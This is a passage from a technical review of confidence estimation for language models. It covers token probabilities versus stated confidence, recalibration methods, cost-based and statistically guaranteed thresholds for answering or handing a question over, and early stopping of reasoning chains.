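Low entropy and a large margin both suggest confidence, but the two measures can rank predictions differently. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit and a margin of 0. A model that gives 0.50 to one token and 0.10 to each of five others has an entropy of 2.16 bits and a margin of 0.40. The second model is less certain by entropy but more certain by margin, although the top token has a probability of 0.50 in both cases.

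### Scores for a longer answer

The probability of a whole answer shrinks with its length. At 0.99 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004. The usual correction is to average the logarithms:

$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(w_t \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{t-1}).$$

$\bar L$ is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. Its exponential, $e^{\bar L}$, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and $e^{-\bar L}$ is the perplexity. We can also average entropy over the answer's tokens.

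Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model answers a question about a date in a sentence of 20 tokens. It gives the year a probability of 0.20 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.99. The whole sentence has a probability of 0.17, but the geometric mean per token is 0.91. If the model had written only the year, both scores would have been 0.20. A wordier answer can therefore have a much higher average even though the model gives the year the same probability.

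### P(True) and the average over confidence numbers

P(True) avoids this problem by having the model judge a finished answer. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the normalised score is

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

It is still a token probability, though, so it can be close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike.

Software can also read the probabilities of the numbers a model might state as its confidence. Suppose a model writes "95" after each of two answers. The first time, it gave "95" a probability of 0.90 and "60" a probability of 0.10. The second time, the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45. The weighted averages are 91.5 and 79.25, even though the model wrote "95" both times.

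In practice this average is often approximate, because many models write a number digit by digit. The formula that Merdjanovska and colleagues use adds an average over the first digit to an average over the second. But the second digit's probabilities depend on which first digit the model wrote, and an interface usually returns them only for that one. In the second case above, the method would give 81.5 instead of 79.25. The formula also has no term for 100. Li and colleagues treat every number from 0 to 100 as a single token, which avoids both problems if the model's vocabulary allows it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the software write "0." first and then reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow:

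$$c = 0.05 + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d).$$

The added 0.05 places each digit in the middle of its interval, so a 9 counts as 0.95.

The results for Qwen3-32B showed that the average makes thresholds easier to place but hardly improves the ranking. It also left that model's ECE almost unchanged. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) used the average in training to give more weight to replies whose confidence was far from the outcome. The average worked no better there than the printed number.

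### Different wordings of one answer

Suppose a model gives one wording of an answer a probability of 0.45 and another wording of the same answer 0.40. The sequence score of the first wording is 0.45, although the model gives the meaning at least 0.85. The score would rank this answer below one with a single natural wording and a probability of 0.60. For a set $c$ of outputs with the same meaning, the probability of the meaning is the sum

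$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c}\prod_i P(s_i \mid x, s_1 \dots s_{i-1}).$$

No one can list every wording of an open answer, so researchers estimate this sum from samples.

### After a chain of reasoning

Reasoning causes the opposite problem. By the time a model writes its final answer, the chain of reasoning usually contains that answer or makes it obvious, so the answer token is easy to predict. If $r$ is the chain, the software reads $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the question and this particular chain. The probability of the answer before the model starts reasoning is an average over all possible chains:

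$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains lead to answer A and 40% lead to answer B, and the model gives 99% probability to whichever answer a chain reaches. Any single run then shows 99% confidence, although the model's overall probability for A is about 60%.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning. They tested models that take images as well as text. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches but the model settled on 3, and its confidence rose sharply as its reasoning approached the wrong number. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, scores based on the answer's tokens were often the best at ranking answers. Those scores ranked answers worse when the model reasoned first, even where accuracy improved, and the decline was larger in the version trained to reason. Longer chains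 of reasoning had lower confidence on average, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

Confidence can rise abruptly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through each chain of reasoning and found that it was mostly near 0 or near 1. In most chains, a single sentence moved it from near 0 to near 1. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. A threshold on this probability can therefore detect when a model has settled on an answer, which may be well before the chain ends, but the same jump occurs when the answer is wrong.

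Stated confidence may benefit more from reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Some of that gain could come from higher accuracy, because a model that always states high confidence becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right.

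### Confidence over the whole chain

Instead of the final token, software can score the chain itself. A method called DeepConf takes the $k = 20$ most probable tokens at each step and computes

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)}.$$

The token confidence $c_t$ is high when one of the top 20 tokens has nearly all the probability, because the negative logarithms of the other 19 probabilities are then large. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the chain by its lowest window average.

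Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that DeepConf's score mostly reflected the length of the chain. She had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B write 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems and compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. The score's AUROC was 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on school problems, while preferring shorter chains gave 0.715 and 0.636. After she removed the part of the score that length could predict, its AUROCs fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance.

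Taking a minimum seems to cause this. Confidence drifts slowly up and down along a chain, so a longer chain has more chances to reach a low point. Within single competition chains, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the number of tokens processed rose from 2,048 to 6,144. When Mallappa shuffled the values, which removed the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15. The result comes from one very small model, and only 127 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Still, any score that takes a minimum over a chain needs to be compared with length.

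### Token probabilities against stated confidence

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B on short factual questions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). The common advice to ask a tuned model for a numerical confidence comes from this result.

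Karmakar and Chatterjee found the reverse in 2026 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They asked for the confidence after the answer and computed both ECEs on the same questions:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: token probability | ECE: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
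| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different gaps between the two ECEs, but they all point the same way.

Much of the disagreement is explained by the difficulty of the questions, which can change which measure is better calibrated even when both measures stay the same. Suppose a model always states 95% confidence and its token probabilities average 70%. If it answers 90% of the questions correctly, its stated confidence is off by 5 points and its token probabilities by 20. If it answers 20% correctly, the errors are 75 and 50 points. The audit supports this explanation. On four easier datasets, the difference between the two ECEs for the same five models was typically near zero or in favour of stated confidence.

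The two studies also measured different things. Tian and colleagues sampled ten replies per question instead of reading token probabilities, and counted how often an answer came up or how often the model judged its answer true. This is closer to measuring agreement between samples. With ten samples, an estimate of a true 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and this noise alone can raise the ECE. Karmakar and Chatterjee used the normalised probability of the option letter, read before the model could write any reasoning.

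The prompt also affected how often the software could read a confidence in a reply. For Mistral 7B on film reviews, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the share of readable replies from 0.2% to 32.4%. The audit left out combinations of model, dataset and prompt with fewer than 80% readable replies, so its averages cover different prompts for different models. Its accuracies may also be too low. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) measured 43.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, compared with 25.9% in the audit. Higher accuracy would reduce the ECE of the stated confidences, but a model that states about 93% confidence and is right 44% of the time would still be badly overconfident.

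Model size may also matter, but the two studies have no model in common. Results for larger recent models are mixed. In the tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence was better than the probability of its chosen label on both ECE (0.235 against 0.283) and AUROC (0.661 against 0.623). For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that the average token probability ranked answers slightly better than the stated confidence. Neither measure is better in every case, so the advice from 2023 needs to be tested on a new model or task before it is applied there.

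### How closely the two signals agree

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, the models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured the normalised probability of the chosen option.

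When they averaged the results for each combination of model, task and prompt, they found that token probability and stated confidence had a correlation of −0.005 in tuned models and 0.26 in base models. Tuned models with higher average token probabilities therefore did not state higher confidence on average. A threshold, however, is applied to individual questions, where the average correlation was 0.172 for tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that could be chance. The association in tuned models is therefore weak but not absent, with one signal accounting for about 3% of the variance in the other.

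A model's token probabilities and stated confidence can correlate weakly partly because they vary little, with nearly all the probabilities close to 1 and nearly all the stated numbers high. In the researchers' statistical analysis, models whose stated numbers varied more tended to have higher correlations, but also larger gaps between the two signals.

Irrelevant text also changed stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues put praise, criticism or a nonsensical remark before the question, stated confidence rose in all three cases, and its correlation with token probability fell. Telling the model to base its stated confidence on its internal probabilities made no significant difference. These results don't show whether stated confidence or token probability is more accurate, because the two can disagree when either or both are wrong.

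### Crowding near 1

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities that base, tuned and reasoning models from several developers gave to the option letters in multiple-choice questions. The questions ranged from general knowledge and school mathematics to graduate-level science (GPQA). Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right, but the tuned Mistral models were an exception.

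Reasoning models differed by developer. In gpt-oss and Magistral, the probabilities were mostly close to 1, as in ordinary tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but could not test it. The pattern may not hold for every task or model size, since Yaldiz and colleagues found that the probability of the decision token in smaller Qwen3 models was nearly always close to 1 after reasoning.

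On long answers, P(True) was also often close to 1 and had no meaningful relation to correctness. A method that multiplied the confidences of all the tokens gave scores near zero for both right and wrong answers.

Müller and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that crowded scores have lost their information and that no recalibration can recover it. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 fall into the same bin of a calibration plot, but a threshold between them still separates the answers. Their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 4.6 and 9.2. If right answers tend to have the higher value, a method such as temperature scaling can spread the scores out again. Testing whether they do requires a ranking measure such as AUROC, which Müller and colleagues did not use to judge the methods.

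### Mean log-probability in small models

Nguyen's results suggest that token probabilities often remain useful for ranking answers by likely correctness in small tuned models. He wanted to know when a small local model should pass a question to a larger one. He compared the mean log-probability of the local model's answer with a classifier trained on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions to predict success from the question alone. The table gives AUROCs for both.

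| Model | MMLU-Pro: mean log-probability | MMLU-Pro: classifier | TriviaQA: mean log-probability | TriviaQA: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

On MMLU-Pro, the mean log-probability was clearly better only for Qwen. On trivia, the classifier was close to chance, because it had learnt which MMLU-Pro questions were easy. The log-probability needed no training and ranked answers better on trivia than on MMLU-Pro. A simpler signal, the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked beforehand whether it could answer correctly, had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.64 on MMLU-Pro.

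An AUROC near 0.7 is less useful in practice than it may sound. On MMLU-Pro, the local models averaged 35.8% accuracy and the larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 78.7%. Sending the larger model the 20% of questions with the lowest log-probability raised overall accuracy to 45.3%, compared with about 44.4% for a random 20%. Sending it 80% of questions raised accuracy to 74.1%, compared with about 70.1% for a random 80%. Selecting by log-probability therefore added about one to four percentage points over random selection.

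### The effect of further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for their own task, which can change the meaning of its token probabilities. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models, from the small BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on translation, question answering and school mathematics. It compared twelve confidence scores, some based on token probabilities and others on differences between repeated outputs, before and after fine-tuning. It used the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how well a score ranks outputs, although the paper calls this calibration. The ratio is 1 if rejecting the least confident outputs first works as well as the best possible order, and 0 if it works no better than a random order.

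Over the 216 combinations of model, task and score, the ratio fell in 112 and rose in 104. The paper concludes that the effect of fine-tuning is unpredictable, but the even split looks at least partly like an artefact. High token probability and low entropy both indicate confidence, so the two should rank outputs similarly. Yet in all 18 combinations of model and task, the ratio for one rose by almost exactly as much as the ratio for the other fell, as would happen if the researchers had treated high entropy as a sign of confidence. Several other scores show the same mirrored pattern.

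For average token probability alone, the ratio rose in 13 of the 18 combinations and fell in five, four of them in mathematics. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved this score's ranking more often than it worsened it, but some changes in both directions were large. In one example, a model's correct answer about lightning had a confidence of 0.39 before fine-tuning, and an incorrect one had a confidence of 0.70 afterwards. A threshold chosen before fine-tuning needs retesting afterwards, even if the ranking has improved.

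### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities, but common software returns only the most probable ones, which may not include the option letters of a multiple-choice question. Müller and colleagues had to leave the base version of Gemma 3 27B out of their test of option letters because the letters were not among its 20 most probable tokens. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the top 200 tokens and still got the full set of letters for only 78.6% of MMLU-Pro questions, although the missing letters had negligible probabilities.

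In August 2026, Merdjanovska and colleagues named OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as examples of commercial services that return no token probabilities, and noted that some others return a limited number. Their list doesn't distinguish between individual models, and access may differ between models on the same service, so a developer has to check the documentation for the exact model. Without token probabilities, a developer can either ask the model for its confidence or sample several answers and compare them.

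## Turning a score into a threshold for stopping

Once a system has a confidence score for each answer, someone has to choose the threshold above which it accepts the answer instead of continuing to work or calling a person. An engineer can adjust the score to match the probability that the answer is correct, then derive the threshold from how bad each outcome would be. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the score as it is and test different thresholds on questions with known answers.

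### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Temperature scaling starts from the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each option before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It divides every logit $z_k$ by the same number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose four options have logits of 8.2, 0, 0 and 0. Without scaling, the top option gets $e^{8.2} \approx 3{,}641$ out of a total of 3,644, a probability of 0.999. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ of 4.1 gives 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the top option gets $e^2 \approx 7.39$ out of 10.39, or 0.71. It is still the top option, so accuracy stays the same. To choose $T$, one tries different values on labelled examples and keeps the value with the lowest calibration error. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used 1,000 separate questions to choose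 $T$ for GPT-4o and other models.

A stated number has no logits, but software can convert it to log-odds, divide by $T$ and convert back. With $T = 2$, 95% becomes 81% and 60% becomes 55%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope $a$ and adds a shift $b$:

$$g(p) = \sigma\Bigl(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, 95% becomes 62% and 60% becomes 31%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, for a single score, temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so software has to replace 100% with a slightly lower number. If a model often writes "100", the choice of replacement can affect the fit, because the log-odds are 4.6 at 99% and 13.8 at 99.9999%.

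Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a particular curve. It sorts the labelled examples by score and computes the share of right answers at each score. If a higher score has a lower share than the score below it, the method merges the two. Suppose a model states confidences of 60, 80, 90 and 95 equally often and is right 50%, 70%, 64% and 85% of the time. Accuracy is lower at 90 than at 80, so the method assigns both scores 67%, the average of their accuracies.

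Platt scaling's shift matters most for weak models. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a positive number, so it can't lower a stated confidence from above 50% to below 50%. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, the best temperature was at the end of the search range, because the model stated high confidence but was right less than half the time. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the ARC questions right. Its ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

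### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Gemma's AUROC on these questions was only 0.516, so even with an ECE of 0.030, its corrected confidence hardly helps pick out the right answers.

Temperature and Platt scaling can't fix this. With a positive slope, both are strictly increasing functions of the score, so they keep the answers in the same order. Any set of answers selected by a threshold on the new scores can also be selected by a threshold on the old ones. The AUROC therefore stays the same, and so does the lowest error rate the system can reach while answering a given share of questions.

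No correction can separate answers that have the same score, such as those from a model that always writes "80%", and isotonic regression creates more ties. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes left only one, so there were fewer places to put a threshold.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature, which is strictly true only when the correction uses a single score. Temperature scaling over several options is a small exception, because the probability of the top option depends on all the logits, and the temperature changes how much the weak options count. Suppose one question has logits of 4.5, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 3, 0, −20 and −20. Their top options start with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95. At a temperature of 4.1 these become 0.50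 and 0.67, so the order reverses.

### A threshold from costs

The 75% threshold in Kalai and colleagues' grading example is one case of a general formula. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and handing the question to a person earns and costs nothing, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is at least zero when

$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

For $c = 4$, the system should answer when its score is 0.8 or above. If handing over carries a penalty of $h$, the expected value of answering only has to exceed $-h$, and the threshold falls to $(c-h)/(1+c)$. With $c = 4$ and $h = 0.5$, it is 0.7. Withholding uncertain outputs is a much older idea than language models. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) cites Chow's 1970 work on it.

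Overconfidence leads to large losses under this rule. A model that states 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time passes the 0.8 threshold and loses 0.5 per answer on average.

A poor correction can make decisions worse. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had language models judge whether another model's answers were right and state a probability for each. The system accepted an answer if the probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise handed it over, for a penalty of 0.5. Applying Platt scaling fitted on other kinds of task raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728 and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. Handing over every answer would have given an average penalty of 0.5, lower than both.

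### Whether another step pays

The threshold of 0.8 doesn't settle whether to keep working, which depends on what another step would add. Suppose the system has to answer eventually, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one nothing. If $p_t$ is the chance of success now and $\kappa$ is the cost of a step, one more step pays when

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] - p_t > \kappa.$$

If a step is worth taking only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.05, a step that would raise it from 0.55 to 0.58 isn't worth taking, but one that would raise it from 0.85 to 0.95 is. Current confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to continue or stop.

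Whether another step is worthwhile also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer scores −4 and a correct one scores 1, each extra success adds 5. A rise of 0.03 in the probability of success is then worth 0.15, so the step at 0.55 becomes worth taking, provided that the system can't hand over.

If a system can hand over a question, another step may be worth taking even when it doesn't improve the answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −4 and handing over scores 0. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right would score −1 on average, so the system would hand over. A check that deducts 0.05 would raise the probability to 0.9 half the time and lower it to 0.3 half the time. The average probability is still 0.6, but at 0.9 the system can answer and score 0.5 on average, and at 0.3 it can still hand over. The check therefore adds 0.25 on average, or 0.20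 after the deduction. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) calls this the option value of continuing.

Looking only one step ahead can stop the work too soon. If the next step adds 0.03 and the one after it adds 0.20, the two together add 0.23 for a cost of 0.10, although the next step alone isn't worth taking. To find the best policy, one works backwards from the last permitted step. With $b$ for the current probability of being right and $V_t(b)$ for the value of acting optimally from step $t$,

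$$V_t(b) = \max\bigl\{\, b - c(1-b),\;\; 0,\;\; \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) \mid b] - \kappa \,\bigr\}.$$

The three terms are the values of answering, handing over and continuing. The probability after the next step, $B_{t+1}$, is still unknown at step $t$. At the last step, the system can only answer or hand over.

This calculation is unnecessary in the monotone case, where once a step is not worth taking, no later step will be either. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) uses this result to show when looking only one step ahead is optimal. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) derives an even simpler rule for a model that repeatedly revises its own output. Under the paper's assumptions, the model can use the same threshold at every stage.

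A fixed threshold works less well when steps differ in cost. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that adds tools one at a time. If the agent looks one step ahead, it should add the next tool only if the expected gain per unit of cost is high enough. A cut-off on relevance scores can't reproduce this rule when two tools have the same score but different costs.

### An error limit from labelled examples

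Often nobody can quantify the harm of an error, or the recalibrated score isn't reliable enough for the formula. An engineer can instead set a limit on the error rate, such as 10%, and look for a threshold that meets it on labelled examples. But a threshold may meet the limit on those examples by luck. Wang and colleagues chose thresholds for Qwen3-8B from 50 competition problems using only the observed error rate, and the error rate on the remaining problems often exceeded the limit.

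The remedy is to add a margin to the observed rate. For $n$ examples and an accepted risk $\delta$ of being wrong about the threshold, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 500 examples and 95% certainty, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 20/1000} \approx 0.055$. A 10% limit therefore requires an observed rate of at most about 4.5%, or 22 errors. With 50 examples the margin is 0.17, so even a threshold with no errors at all can't satisfy a 10% limit.

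Learn-then-Test, a method from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, treats the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, one starts from the assumption that its true error rate is above the limit $\alpha$. If it made $k$ errors on the $n$ examples, one computes how likely so few errors would be at an error rate of exactly $\alpha$:

$$P\bigl[\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le k\bigr],$$

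where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent attempts. If this probability is at most $\delta$, the threshold passes. This exact test allows 38 errors in the example, compared with Hoeffding's 22. For a 5% limit it needs at least 59 examples, because only then does a clean record become sufficiently unlikely ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$).

The same group's conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. As *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* explains, it bounds the expected error rate, whereas Learn-then-Test ensures with a stated probability that the chosen threshold meets the limit. If raising the threshold never adds errors, conformal risk control requires only $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$, which allows 49 errors in the example. The error rate then averages at most 10% over all the samples an engineer might have drawn, but a threshold chosen from an unlucky sample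 can have a higher error rate.

One also has to decide whether to measure the error rate over all questions or only over those answered. If a system answers 250 of 500 questions and gets 25 wrong, its error rate is 5% over all questions but 10% over those answered. Wang and colleagues limit the first rate, while Shen limits the second, which is closer to what a user experiences but reduces the relevant sample to the 250 answered questions.

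### Trying many thresholds

Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% certainty. If an engineer tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most convenient one that passes, the chance of choosing an unsafe one can be much higher than 5%. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ (here 5%) by the number of thresholds, so each of the 20 has to pass at 99.75% certainty. The table shows how many errors each method allows with 500 examples and a 10% limit.

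| Method | Promise | Errors allowed, one threshold | Errors allowed, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | Limit met with 95% certainty | 22 | 11 |
| Exact binomial test | Limit met with 95% certainty | 38 | 31 |
| Conformal risk control | Limit met on average | 49 | 49, if raising the threshold never adds errors |

Wang and colleagues describe this correction but did not apply it in their experiments, although they chose among several signals as well as thresholds.

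Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$. The engineer orders the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels, tests each at the full 95% confidence level and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* combined this with the exact test, and its learned rule for stopping a chain of reasoning saved 22.7% of tokens on average. Dividing $\delta$ among all the thresholds instead reduced the saving to 13.8%, and using Hoeffding's inequality reduced it to 0.9%.

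Leaving out the correction can weaken the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested 100 thresholds and picked the loosest that passed an exact test at the 95% confidence level. With three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, the error rate on new questions exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. The missing correction, together with chance variation in the test sets of 586 questions, is a likelier cause than the small calibration sets they blame, because an exact test is valid for any sample size.

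A guarantee can be hard to get with the correction. Shen used 200 labelled questions per dataset and an error limit of 20%, and only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset had a threshold that passed. None passed with a limit of 10%. Gemma 3 12B failed at 20% on ARC even though it got 89.2% of the test questions right and would have stayed within the limit by answering every question. A failed test may therefore mean only that there are too few labels.

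### New tasks, prompts and models

These guarantees assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and that the model and prompt stay the same. Under these conditions, thresholds can transfer well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on half of each dataset to make the model abstain at a chosen rate, and the abstention rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of that target on average. An abstention rate is easier to match than an error rate because it doesn't depend on which answers are right.

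The guarantee can fail when a threshold is applied to a new task. Shen took thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% error limit and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.9% of the questions and exceeded the limit by 29.6 points. Its threshold accepted nearly all of the model's answers on both tasks, but the model's accuracy was 75.8% on ARC and 50.7% on TruthfulQA.

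*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* moved stopping rules from one task to another in 44 combinations. The rules were supposed to lose at most 5% of questions, where a lost question is one the model would have answered correctly with its full reasoning but got wrong when stopped early. A fixed token budget and a learned rule each exceeded this limit in 18 combinations, with losses of up to 50.8% and 45.0% respectively. They mostly failed when moved from a task with short chains of reasoning to one with longer chains. In the other direction, they usually stayed within the limit but saved much less than they could have.

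Even the same task can become harder over time. Salem and colleagues calibrated thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials. This exaggerates the effect because they defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold, but when they defined it by another model's score, Qwen3-4B still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

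Making the prompt for Qwen3-4B more formal had little effect on the error rate, which was 7.8%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 20.3%, twice the limit. Choosing a new threshold with labelled examples from that prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions, compared with 67.4% under the old threshold.

The evidence on model updates is less direct. In Shen's comparison, a single temperature fitted across all models and both datasets gave an average ECE of 0.157, one per dataset gave 0.155, and one for each combination of model and dataset gave 0.072. Shen tested different models rather than versions of the same one, but the results suggest that a correction fitted to one model may not suit its successor.

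Recalibration maps can also fail to transfer. Afrin and Shihab fitted them on one of eight kinds of task, such as arithmetic, code or summaries, and applied them to another. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers and temperature scaling in 13%. This difference is consistent with Platt scaling's use of a shift that adjusts for accuracy on the original task. But each fit used only 24 examples, so some of the failures are probably noise. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a correction based on token probabilities worked well on its original data but did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between two sets of mathematics problems.

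Wang and colleagues transferred thresholds between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and the error rate stayed within the limit when they used Hoeffding's margin. That margin is wide for small samples, which may have left room for the change of subject. Thresholds transferred less well from short to long chains of reasoning, especially the lower threshold, at which the system gives up on a question.

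Afrin and Shihab use a simple example to prove that no method can guarantee a repair without labels from the new task. Suppose every new question looks the same to the system and gets the same score. The answers might be right 25% or 75% of the time, and the unlabelled data can't show which. Whatever probability the system reports will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

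A few labels can improve calibration. With 16 labelled examples from the new task, temperature scaling made the Brier score worse in only 9% of Afrin and Shihab's transfers, and the average score fell from 0.414 to about 0.243. Always stating 50% would have scored 0.25, so much of the gain may come from moving overconfident estimates towards 50%.

Guaranteeing an error rate takes more labels. A system that makes no errors on 16 examples could have a true error rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, recalibration on the new task brought the average loss back under 5% in all 44 combinations. But with only 25 or 50 labelled questions, no rule for stopping early passed the test, so the model had to finish its reasoning on every question.

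## Stopping a chain of reasoning early

Reasoning models often reach their answer long before they finish reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* gives an example in which Qwen3-32B is told that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and is asked how old Allen will be in ten years. The model gave the right answer, 109, after 1,060 tokens of reasoning. When interrupted after 0, 128, 256 and 384 tokens, it answered 99, 99, 112 and 119, but from 512 tokens on it answered 109 at every interruption (512, 768 and 1,024). Stopping at 512 tokens would have cut the reasoning by about half without changing the answer.

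To get each provisional answer, the software copies the reasoning so far, marks the copy as finished, adds a phrase such as "Final answer:" and has the model complete the text. If the stopping rule isn't met, the software discards the answer and the model continues from the original text, so the interruption doesn't affect the later reasoning. Some methods pause after a set number of tokens, others at blank lines or at words such as "wait".

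Choosing the score is difficult. In the example, stopping after two identical answers in a row would end the reasoning at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's present age.

### Confidence and entropy

Chenxu Yang and colleagues introduced an early method, DEER (dynamic early exit in reasoning), in 2025. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), DEER pauses where the reasoning changes direction, prompts the model for a provisional answer and averages the probabilities of that answer's tokens. Users choose the threshold for stopping by experiment; *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used 0.9.

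After a chain of reasoning, the answer's probability is often close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues found this with Qwen3 models, so in addition to high probability they required the model to generate the marker that closes its reasoning by itself after the provisional answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Using the closing marker alone gave higher accuracy than using confidence alone.

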